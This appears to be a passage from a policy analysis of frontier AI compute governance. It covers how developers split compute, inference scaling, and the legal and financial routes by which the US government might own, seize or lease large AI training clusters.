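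Generating accounts for only a quarter of the operations here, but it uses chips inefficiently, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips often wait for data from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. If the generators manage 5% and the trainer 30%, the round takes about 180 H100-hours of generating and 90 of training, so two thirds of the chips would be doing inference.

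The trainer needs the same fast internal network as any other training cluster, but the generators don't need to communicate with each other. A copy of this model takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits in one server with eight H100s. Over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, a site could return all 160 million tokens in less than a second and receive the new parameters in about a minute. The generators could keep working with the old copy in the meantime, although their attempts would come from a slightly outdated model.

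Under a cutoff of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a company could keep its training cluster just below the cutoff and rent another 200,000 chips in small data centers around the country. Together they could do a reinforcement-learning job that would take 300,000 chips on a single campus. A rule that aggregates chips by shared use would count all of them, but one based on fast links might count only the training cluster.

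### How developers divide their compute

The best public figures come from company filings, press reports and outside estimates:

| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

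Only a small part of research and development compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on such runs in 2024, including pre-training and post-training. That was roughly 10% of its research and development compute spending and 7% of its total compute spending. The rest of the research and development spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs made up 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, and 22.6% at MiniMax.

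These percentages measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the figure falls to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

The 2025 split for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It is consistent with a projected $9 billion for research and development compute and reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. The Anthropic figures for 2025 rest on press reports, one of which gave the company's own "optimistic" projections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that the two companies count compute differently. Anthropic pays for the computing when a cloud company sells access to Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's equivalent service.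 How this computing is counted could change an estimate of either developer's compute by 10% to 25%.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times the amount a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that expense went to serving customers.

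There is much less evidence on how developers divide a final run's compute between pre-training and post-training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4, but that is one model from one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, though probably more on the project in total, including experiments. A training-compute threshold could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

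### More computation for each answer

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation used on each question. The second effect is called inference scaling. A developer can use more computation on a question by letting a model reason for longer, or by having many copies try different approaches and combining their results.

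In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) examines how inference scaling affects rules that assume capability comes from large training runs. Ord cites estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Each tenfold increase in inference would have to be worth a 5.6-fold increase in training, which is within the estimated range, but the gain would have to continue through four such increases. Ord notes that performance often stops improving before then.

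The 10^24 FLOP in this example is also the ceiling for a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer could obey that ceiling and still get much stronger results on a few chosen problems by using more inference. Doing so for every user would be prohibitively expensive, because if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

Ord expects inference scaling to reduce the need for very large data centers, since companies can serve users from many smaller ones. Governments would then learn less by watching the biggest sites. In the first version of the analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord thought the change could derail governance based on training-compute thresholds. Ord is more cautious in the later version, pointing out that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable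 systems will probably still come from large training runs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) leaves the implications of inference scaling as an open research question.

Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models post-trained to make good use of extra inference. He also suggests testing what models can do with a large inference budget. Like other rules about models, both proposals suit licensing better than ownership.

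Developers can also use extra inference during training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Two copies of the model played 25,000 games, using thousands of calls to the model to search ahead before each move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After about 1,160 rounds, it played at a professional level without searching. Ord says it is unclear whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, inference clusters would produce much of the improvement that a law on training clusters was meant to control.

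### The Navier–Stokes computation

In September 2026, OpenAI used large-scale inference to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that exchanged messages, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

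OpenAI has not published the number of chips, the FLOP or the model's size. Executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

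Those figures allow a rough estimate of the cluster's size. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the range that Denain and Wu use, $6.5 million buys 2.2 to 4.3 million H100-hours, or 25,000 to 49,000 H100s running for 88 hours. The true number could be lower, since public prices include a profit, or higher if the internal model cost more to run than Astra.

A second estimate uses the number of tokens written. If the model used 1 trillion parameters for each token, which is a guess, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. About 17,000 H100s running at 5% of peak speed could do that in 88 hours. This estimate leaves out the computation the agents needed to read each other's messages, which may have been considerable.

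Both estimates are well below a cutoff of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and between 1% and 3% of Colossus 2. A private company that had the model could have done the search on a cluster below the cutoff. It probably could not have trained the model on such a cluster, so a public monopoly on frontier training would still have mattered. But the state would have controlled the result only while it kept the model to itself.

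A related problem, about fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. That would need only about 170 H100s under the second estimate's assumptions.

The project also shows how training and use overlap. OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and was still training it during the search. When a better version became available, the company moved the agents to it.

### Capacity and use

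A company can use the same data center to train a model one week and serve customers the next. Northfield might use its Ohio campus for a training run in March and April, then use all 500,000 H100-equivalents there to run the finished model. Under a rule based on capacity, the campus's classification would stay the same throughout. Under a rule based on use, it would change in May, and somebody would have to check what the chips were running.

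Scher and colleagues would have inspectors first establish whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They hope that more secure chips will eventually allow finer distinctions. Reinforcement learning complicates the task, because a generator looks like any other server that runs a model. The best clue may be how often the model changes. A server that answers customers might receive a new version every few weeks, while a generator receives one after every round of training.

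Their treaty also has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. A lower limit makes sense because a developer can start from a strong existing model and use all the allowed compute to improve it. Grok 4's post-training took about 10^26 FLOP by Ord's figure, a thousand times the post-training limit.

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take between one and four years to reach this limit at 5% to 20% of peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about two hours at the efficiency in the earlier example. A post-training limit on a large cluster therefore restricts only how the cluster is used, and it requires continuous monitoring however the state defines the cluster.

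Any such limit also has to specify whether generated attempts count. According to Ord, they do under the European Union's AI Act, because inference during training is part of a model's training compute. A law that counted only the trainer's operations would leave out a quarter of the computing in the example above, or 77% if the trainer learned from just one attempt in ten.

### Owning clusters or controlling models

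The simplest rule is state ownership of every large cluster, whatever its use. Officials would not have to distinguish a generator from a chatbot, and a company could not avoid the rule by switching to inference before an inspection. But the state would take over much ordinary business. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve roughly a billion users. The rule would still not cover generators and customer service in smaller data centers.

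If the state owned only the clusters used to change a model's weights, or parameters, more of the industry would stay private. The state would still own much more than the clusters used for final training runs, since most experiments train a model of some kind. The law would need a minimum size too, because a hospital that adapts a small model to its own records also changes weights.

Northfield could convert a private inference hall into a training cluster without buying any chips. If the state owned the training halls, it would therefore also have to issue licenses restricting the remaining large halls to inference. The licenses could require operators to register each model they ran and get permission to replace it. Requiring approval for every new version would make reinforcement learning impractical at these sites, but a slow regulator would also delay security fixes and ordinary improvements.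 Smaller sites could still host generators unless the licenses covered them too.

The state could instead control the models' stored parameters. Inference requires them, so this would cover inference wherever it took place. The government could keep the only complete copies in guarded facilities and sell the models' answers to customers, although customers could use those answers to train their own models (distillation).

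Ord argues that heavy use of inference makes stolen parameters less valuable to a thief who wants to run a model at scale, because the thief still has to pay for the chips. Someone who stole OpenAI's internal model would need tens of thousands of H100s to repeat the Navier–Stokes search as quickly. This is much weaker protection against a thief who wants help with one dangerous task. A few hundred chips might be enough for a problem like the one that 100 agents solved, and a cluster that small would be far below any cutoff in the ownership proposals.

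The state would also have to start controlling stored models before their release. Ord warns that a company could use inference during training to greatly improve a model, then keep it for internal use without outsiders knowing. The AI Act's oversight begins only when a company places the model on the European market. A state that owned the training cluster could claim each new model as soon as its contractor saved the file, but if a model were trained on a private cluster, officials would first have to learn that it existed.

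## How a government would acquire and run a cluster

A government that wanted to own Northfield's Ohio campus would need legal authority to acquire it, money to pay for it and people who could run it. The United States is the obvious example because nearly all the known large clusters are there. A federal agency could build a new cluster, buy one, or condemn one, which means taking it through a court and paying compensation. It could also leave a campus in private hands and direct its use under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President steer industry for national defense. Barnett and Scher treat the legal pathway to a national AI project as an open research question. Every route would require Congress to act, even if only to provide money.

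### The price of one site

Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by mid-2026, when it had about three quarters of its present capacity. If its power demand grew in step with its computing capacity, it drew about 935 megawatts at the time:

$35.8 billion ÷ 0.935 gigawatts ≈ $38 billion per gigawatt

A copy of the whole site, at 1.246 gigawatts, would cost about $48 billion. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, assumes that computing hardware makes up about 80% of the cost. On that assumption, $38 billion would go on hardware, which has a short life, and $10 billion on everything else.

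### Building a new cluster

The Department of Energy has relevant experience because it already owns supercomputers at its national laboratories. The government lacks the money for a cluster, though, and the timing of Congress's budget could hold up a project even if most members supported it. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) describes a stopgap law that barred agencies from starting any project that had no funding in the previous fiscal year. If Congress wanted a government monopoly, it would also have to pass a separate ban on private ownership of the largest clusters.

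Getting electricity could take longer than building the cluster. Berg and Ho note that xAI built the original Colossus in just over four months, whereas power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years. In April 2026, President Trump issued two determinations that made grid equipment and large energy projects eligible for aid under the Defense Production Act. Less than three months later, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026). States generally can't block a federal facility without Congress's consent, but a federal cluster would still compete for electricity. In the mid-Atlantic grid region alone, companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers, about 30% of the region's 2025 summer peak demand.

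### Buying a cluster, or shares in its owner

Buying an existing campus avoids the wait but requires a willing seller. Title III of the Defense Production Act authorizes some purchases, and presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes support under the act for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

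Cost is the bigger obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title III purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall require an act of Congress, although the President can waive this requirement in a national emergency. At Colossus 2's cost, $50 million would buy about 1,500 H100-equivalents. One copy of Colossus 2 would cost more than the roughly $30.4 billion the Defense Department requested for all its work under the Act in fiscal 2027, much of which was for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

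The government has shown more interest in buying shares. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts federal stakes in 40 companies. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the two companies if investors turn against them.

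A government could buy an AI developer without getting the clusters the developer uses. If it bought all of OpenAI and Anthropic, it would acquire valuable models and many rental contracts, but it would still rent the Abilene cluster from Oracle and the New Carlisle cluster from Amazon.

### Condemnation and the steel seizure case

The Constitution requires the federal government to pay just compensation when it takes private property by eminent domain. Governments already use this power to help data centers. *70% of Americans don’t want data centers built nearby* (Collins, 2026) describes landowners forced to sell property for the infrastructure that serves data centers.

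Federal officials can condemn real estate that Congress has authorized them to acquire. Under a 1931 law, the government can gain title immediately by filing a declaration in court and depositing its own estimate of the price. A judge or jury settles the final price later, and the government pays any shortfall with interest. For Colossus 2, the deposit might be tens of billions of dollars. The 1946 Act let the Commission pay only half its estimate at first if the owner objected.

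No existing law specifically authorizes the government to acquire frontier-scale training clusters. The general condemnation laws cover land and buildings, but about 80% of a cluster's cost is in hardware that technicians can unplug and remove. An owner could argue that the chips are movable property and that the government has acquired only the land and building. Title II of the Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let that power expire in 1953.

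A President who did not wait for a new law would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Truman relied on no particular statute, and government lawyers argued that the President's constitutional powers as a whole were enough.

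The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such an order needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that this one had neither. Title II was still in force, but the administration had not followed its procedure, which it considered too slow for the crisis.

Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a President's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the President acted against Congress's wishes. The steel seizure fell in the last group because Congress had considered giving the President that power in 1947 and decided against it. The owner of a seized cluster could make a similar argument, citing the expiry of Title II. *The AI Executive Order*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster on the 2023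 reporting rules, applies the same principle to AI, stating that an executive order binds private companies only if the President's authority comes from Congress or the Constitution.

*Youngstown* limits what the President can do alone, but Congress could still authorize the seizure of large clusters and pay for them. A 1948 statute still in force lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers goods for the armed forces and would be an awkward basis for seizing a data center. A new law would need to name the chips as well as the buildings, and probably the software and power contracts required to run them.

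### What an aging cluster is worth

Just compensation normally means the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Few companies could afford a whole frontier campus, so a court would have few comparable sales to look at. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive. Berg and Ho spread the cost of AI hardware evenly over four years. On that schedule, Northfield's campus, which cost about $16 billion, loses $3.2 billion of value a year, or almost $9 million a day.

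Suppose the state takes the campus when it is two years old. The valuation depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Hardware | Buildings and other equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cost, with hardware spread over four years | $6.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Original cost, with hardware spread over six years | $8.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Cost of new hardware with the same capacity | $7.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
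| Rent from two more years of full use | – | – | $13 billion to $26 billion |

The third row uses Berg and Ho's assumption that computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. The last row is based on rents of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and leaves out electricity, staff and idle time, so the true rent-based value would be lower. Northfield would still want the court to consider a rent-based valuation, because old chips can earn a great deal while computing power is scarce. The government would prefer the same method if the AI industry slumped. The table ignores any fall in the value of the buildings, though a hall whose cooling suits only old servers would also lose value.

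After buying a cluster, the state would also have to keep paying to expand it, or the cluster would soon be an ordinary data center. If Northfield's campus were just large enough to be at the frontier, and the frontier kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the state would have to add 1.15 million H100-equivalents in the following year. If each dollar then bought 1.3 times as much computing as before, the hardware alone would cost about $23 billion, more than the whole campus cost when new.

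### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Act could let the government use much of a cluster without owning it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reads it as allowing the President to make companies accept national defense contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The government could then claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project had enough for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could come close to nationalization without the government taking over any company, but acknowledges that lawyers dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

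Under this reading, officials might order SpaceXAI to train a federal model on Colossus 2 ahead of its other work. They might also direct Nvidia's newest chips to the same project. SpaceXAI would keep its campus and receive payment for its services.

Some of these orders have much stronger legal support than others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes the power to put government orders first as well established. The powers to compel a new contract and to allocate supplies are largely untested. Rozenshtein cites the retired judge James Baker, who notes that some agencies think they can order products a company does not normally make, but finds no clear support for this in the Act's text. Federal regulations let companies reject such orders by default. A cloud company that already rents out chips would therefore have a weak objection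 to renting them to the government, while a developer that kept its whole cluster for itself could argue that it had never sold computing time.

Using the Act to stop others from training AI models is harder to defend than using it to obtain computing power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reports critics' argument that Congress meant the Act to secure supplies of critical materials, and concludes that broad limits on AI models would need explicit authority from Congress.

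The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers having officials allocate chips only to companies that meet licensing conditions. It describes this as an "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely use of Title I of the Defense Production Act. But it also describes as legally dubious the objection that the Act covers only production and never restriction. No court has settled whether a power to distribute scarce chips includes a power to deny them to a particular kind of user.

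The government nearly tested the Act in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, according to Lawfare. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat can change a company's behavior even if the government might lose in court.

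The Act is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for the September stopgap law, extends the Act's main powers only to December 11, 2026. A House bill would renew them for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Under the text before the US Congress, the President could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. A monopoly that depended on allocating chips would then last about 18 months at most. Congress would have to explicitly authorize control of computing power for the monopoly to last longer.

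### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, by the end of 2027. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

The figure comes from two estimates. In the first, the government spends as large a share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, for three years. A 100-day run on the resulting hardware would perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming 40% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic. In the second, the project pools most of the AI hardware in the country, including what companies were expected to buy by 2027. That gives 27 million H100-equivalents and roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

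The United States has acquired chips faster than Berg and Ho's scenario required. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. If the United States still had about three quarters of them, it had 24 million, close to the projected total with more than a year to go. But those chips are spread across many companies and sites. The largest site, Colossus 2, has about a twentieth of the capacity that Berg and Ho imagined in one project. On their assumptions, it could do about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it could do about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in the same time by the end of 2027, a fifth of their estimate.

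Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, partly by assuming that chips at 40% utilization draw 40% of their full power. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to H100-equivalents, the same capacity would need about 23 gigawatts, though more efficient chips would reduce that. A national project would therefore probably have to link many campuses. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before a training run of this size.

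### Who runs a government-owned cluster

The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, employs the people who operate its supercomputers. The government reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee. A state that took over Northfield's campus could make the same arrangement with Northfield, whose engineers would keep their employer and their salaries. This matters because the engineers could resign after a takeover, and much of what they know about keeping the machines running may not be written down. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* raises such tacit knowledge as an issue for any takeover.

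The contract would have to specify who holds the weights. If Northfield could leave with a copy of each finished model, the state would control future training runs but not how finished models are used. If the state kept the only complete copy, it would have more control, but developers might be reluctant to bring their best methods to the site. If the state kept weights that were already on the disks when it arrived, it might owe compensation for them as well as for the campus, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. A leading model could be worth more than the campus.

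Whoever schedules training runs would have considerable power over the industry. If each run took two months and used the whole campus, there would be room for only six a year, and the company that went first could gain a lead over the rest. Northfield should not choose the order if it is also a customer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, that would approve or reject new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. If a contractor operated the cluster, those staff would work for the company whose run they were stopping, so they would need protection from dismissal.

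Someone would also have to pay for new chips. Congress could, but it would have to approve the money repeatedly, and agencies generally cannot commit funds before Congress provides them. If the contractor bought the chips and kept title to them, the state would eventually own a building full of private hardware, which is closer to custody than to ownership. Fees from users are more promising. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a fully rented campus of Northfield's size would bring in $6.6 billion to $13 billion a year before expenses, compared with $3.2 billion of hardware depreciation. Congress would have to let the agency keep the fees, which would normally go to the Treasury.

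### Private customers of a seized site

If the state took Northfield's campus while half its chips were running software for hospitals, banks and other businesses, Northfield would receive compensation, but those customers might not. In October 1917 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire 1918 output of steel plate for the war, and the Omnia Commercial Company lost a profitable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and owed Omnia nothing.

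A customer that leases a hall or a building has a stronger claim, because courts treat a lease as property. If the government condemned the Abilene site, OpenAI's right to payment could therefore depend on how its agreement with Oracle describes the arrangement. A business that only buys computing time would probably receive no compensation, as happened to Omnia.

Northfield might also seek compensation for the customers it lost. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner was owed compensation for its lost customer routes. Courts are less generous when a taking is permanent, reasoning that the owner can move the business elsewhere. That reasoning would apply poorly to Northfield if the same law prohibited it from owning another large cluster.

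Customers would have little recourse under the Defense Production Act either, because one section protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract to comply with an order under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists this section among the few that do not expire with the rest of the Act.

A government could reduce the disruption by honoring existing contracts for a time. But if it waited two years before using the campus for training, the chips would have lost half their value on Berg and Ho's depreciation schedule. If smaller private data centers had room, the government could instead move customers there, since those sites can handle most inference. Until the customers left, the government would have their data on its machines. Congress would need to decide whether officials could look at it, and the contractor would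 need a way to block their access.

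## AI data centers on United States federal land

Since 2025, the United States has offered companies federal land to build new training clusters on, but it has not taken over any company's cluster. Most of that land is at Energy Department sites where the government once made nuclear material. The government still owns the land, and a private developer pays for nearly everything on it.

### Executive Order 14141 and its successor

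President Biden began the program six days before leaving office with *Executive Order 14141* (2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could have a "frontier AI data center" running by the end of 2027. It defined this as one that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art.

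The definition resembles the 1946 test for which atomic plants could stay private, but its cutoff would rise as frontier AI advanced. A law meant to cover only the most capable clusters could borrow it, although Biden used it to invite private builders rather than exclude them.

All of the deadlines in President Biden's order fell after President Trump took office. The Department of Energy published a list of 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July, Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14318, which also offered faster permits to large data centers. A day later, the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites to go forward: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the effort part of "the next Manhattan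 Project", according to the department, though in the original Manhattan Project the government owned the plants as well as the land.

That fall the department asked companies for proposals. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) lists about 44,000 acres in Idaho, 3,103 acres at Savannah River and two locations at Oak Ridge. The department then requested proposals for Paducah in November.

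### Where each site stands

The largest project is at a fifth site, the former Portsmouth uranium plant in southern Ohio. The table gives each site's latest public status. The capacity column uses Colossus 2's ratio of 845 watts per H100-equivalent, so more efficient chips would raise the figures.

| Site | Developer | Planned power | Approximate capacity (H100-equivalents) | Latest public status |
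|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 gigawatts | 11.8 million | Lease not yet complete in August 2026; first phase due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | 2.1 million | Lease not yet complete in August 2026; construction due to end in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | 1.2 million | Lease negotiations announced in July 2026 |
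| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | – | – | Department turning down proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Apparently none named | – | – | Selection expected in December 2025 |

The Portsmouth campus would have eight times the capacity of Colossus 2. However, its first phase of about 800 megawatts would hold about 950,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, fewer than Colossus 2 already has. Even if chips in 2028 do twice as much work per watt, that phase will probably open with much less computing power than the largest private sites.

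At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data center, and the power company NextEra Energy will build and own 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. When the department announced the project in July, the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

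Amentum, an engineering contractor, is at an earlier stage. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency in charge of nuclear weapons, chose it to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. The NNSA (2026) cautioned that the selection "does not constitute a final lease award". The data center would run on gas at first and nuclear power later.

The Department of Energy has scaled back its plans for data centers at Oak Ridge. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department had received proposals but would concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A spokesman did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The department has had more success there with nuclear companies. Its *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) puts the land transferred to the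 community at more than 2,500 acres. Businesses plan to enrich uranium, make reactor fuel and build small reactors on that land.

Developers like these sites because many already have heavy transmission lines and because building there lets them avoid local zoning fights. On ordinary public lands, by contrast, a developer needs a right-of-way and opponents have more chances to intervene, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. Residents and environmental groups are already in court fighting a plan to build on such land in Nevada. But federal control of a site removes only one bottleneck, as Bazilian and Owens (2026) point out in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*. The developer still needs a lease, environmental review, power, financing and several years of construction.

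### What the government owns

The Idaho offer shows how little a federal landlord may provide. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* describes long-term leases "solely funded by the applicants". Developers could not use the laboratory's internal power network, its federal water rights or a government fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. They would have to build, operate and eventually decommission the data center.

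The department also set no minimum data center size at its Idaho site. Leasing land to willing developers does not select clusters by size, so a small data center could be built on federal land while the largest clusters in the country were on private land, as Colossus 2 is.

Ownership at Portsmouth is more complicated. Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was in advanced talks to rent the campus from SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The headline calls the data center "federally owned", but the article describes something narrower:

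| Part of the Portsmouth project | Who would own or control it |
|---|---|
| Land | US government, leasing to SB Energy |
| Electricity | US government |
| Power plant operation | SB Energy, for a fee from the government |
| Data center campus | SB Energy, as developer, leasing to an AI company |
| Chips | OpenAI, if it becomes the tenant and completes a purchase worth up to $350 billion |

Japan agreed to fund the gas power project in return for lower American tariffs. The two governments will share the proceeds from the electricity until Japan has recovered its money, and the United States will then receive 90%.

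The federal government therefore has a commercial stake in the campus and some say in who uses it. Smith reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get the electricity, and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also approached him about the site. The terms were unsettled in July, and the OpenAI deal could still have collapsed.

### What a landlord can control

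A landlord's powers depend on what the lease contains, and the government has not published the leases for these projects. Biden's order gives the best public picture of what such a lease *could* contain. It instructed the two departments to require, where the law and the public interest allowed, that tenants:

- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which would also protect "AI model weights";
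- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models that they developed, ran or stored at the site;
- report their investors, and exclude any whom the departments considered a security risk;
- give the government access to their models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates;
- plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms.

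These terms would have regularly informed officials about what was happening inside a frontier cluster, which is a large part of the purpose of custody. But none of them required permission for a training run or gave officials a way to halt one. Trump revoked the order before anyone signed a lease under it, so the terms no longer bind the departments, though negotiators could still put similar ones into a new lease.

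Suppose Northfield had built its campus on leased federal land in Idaho, and officials became alarmed two weeks into a two-month training run. If the lease did not mention training runs, owning the land would do little to help the government stop the run. Even if Northfield had broken a security term, the lease would probably entitle the company to notice and time to fix the problem, and if that took thirty days, the run would be most of the way to completion.

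Ending the lease would also be a blunt remedy. Northfield would have to leave, but it would still own its chips and could resume the run elsewhere. The government would get back the land, possibly after Northfield had removed the buildings as part of decommissioning. To take the cluster itself, the government would still have to buy or seize it.

The government could write a stronger termination clause. Federal law on leasing military land, for example, makes leases revocable at any time unless the department concerned decides that omitting this power serves national defense or the public interest. A developer borrowing tens of billions of dollars would press hard for the omission, because banks would not want repayment to depend on an official's goodwill. They would have the same concern about a clause that let officials interrupt training.

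Federal officials have the most leverage before they sign a lease. They can refuse a tenant, ask for an inspector's office inside the building, or insist on a switch that federal staff can operate. After signing, the lease also binds the government, and a later administration that wanted stricter terms might have to negotiate or pay damages.

Portsmouth comes closest to government custody because whoever controls the electricity can stop every chip on the campus. But SB Energy would operate the power plant, so an order to cut the supply would go to the same company that rents out the data center. No public account of the project mentions federal engineers at the switchgear. The government would have even less control over the power supply at Paducah, where NextEra will own the power plant and a local cooperative will sell the electricity.

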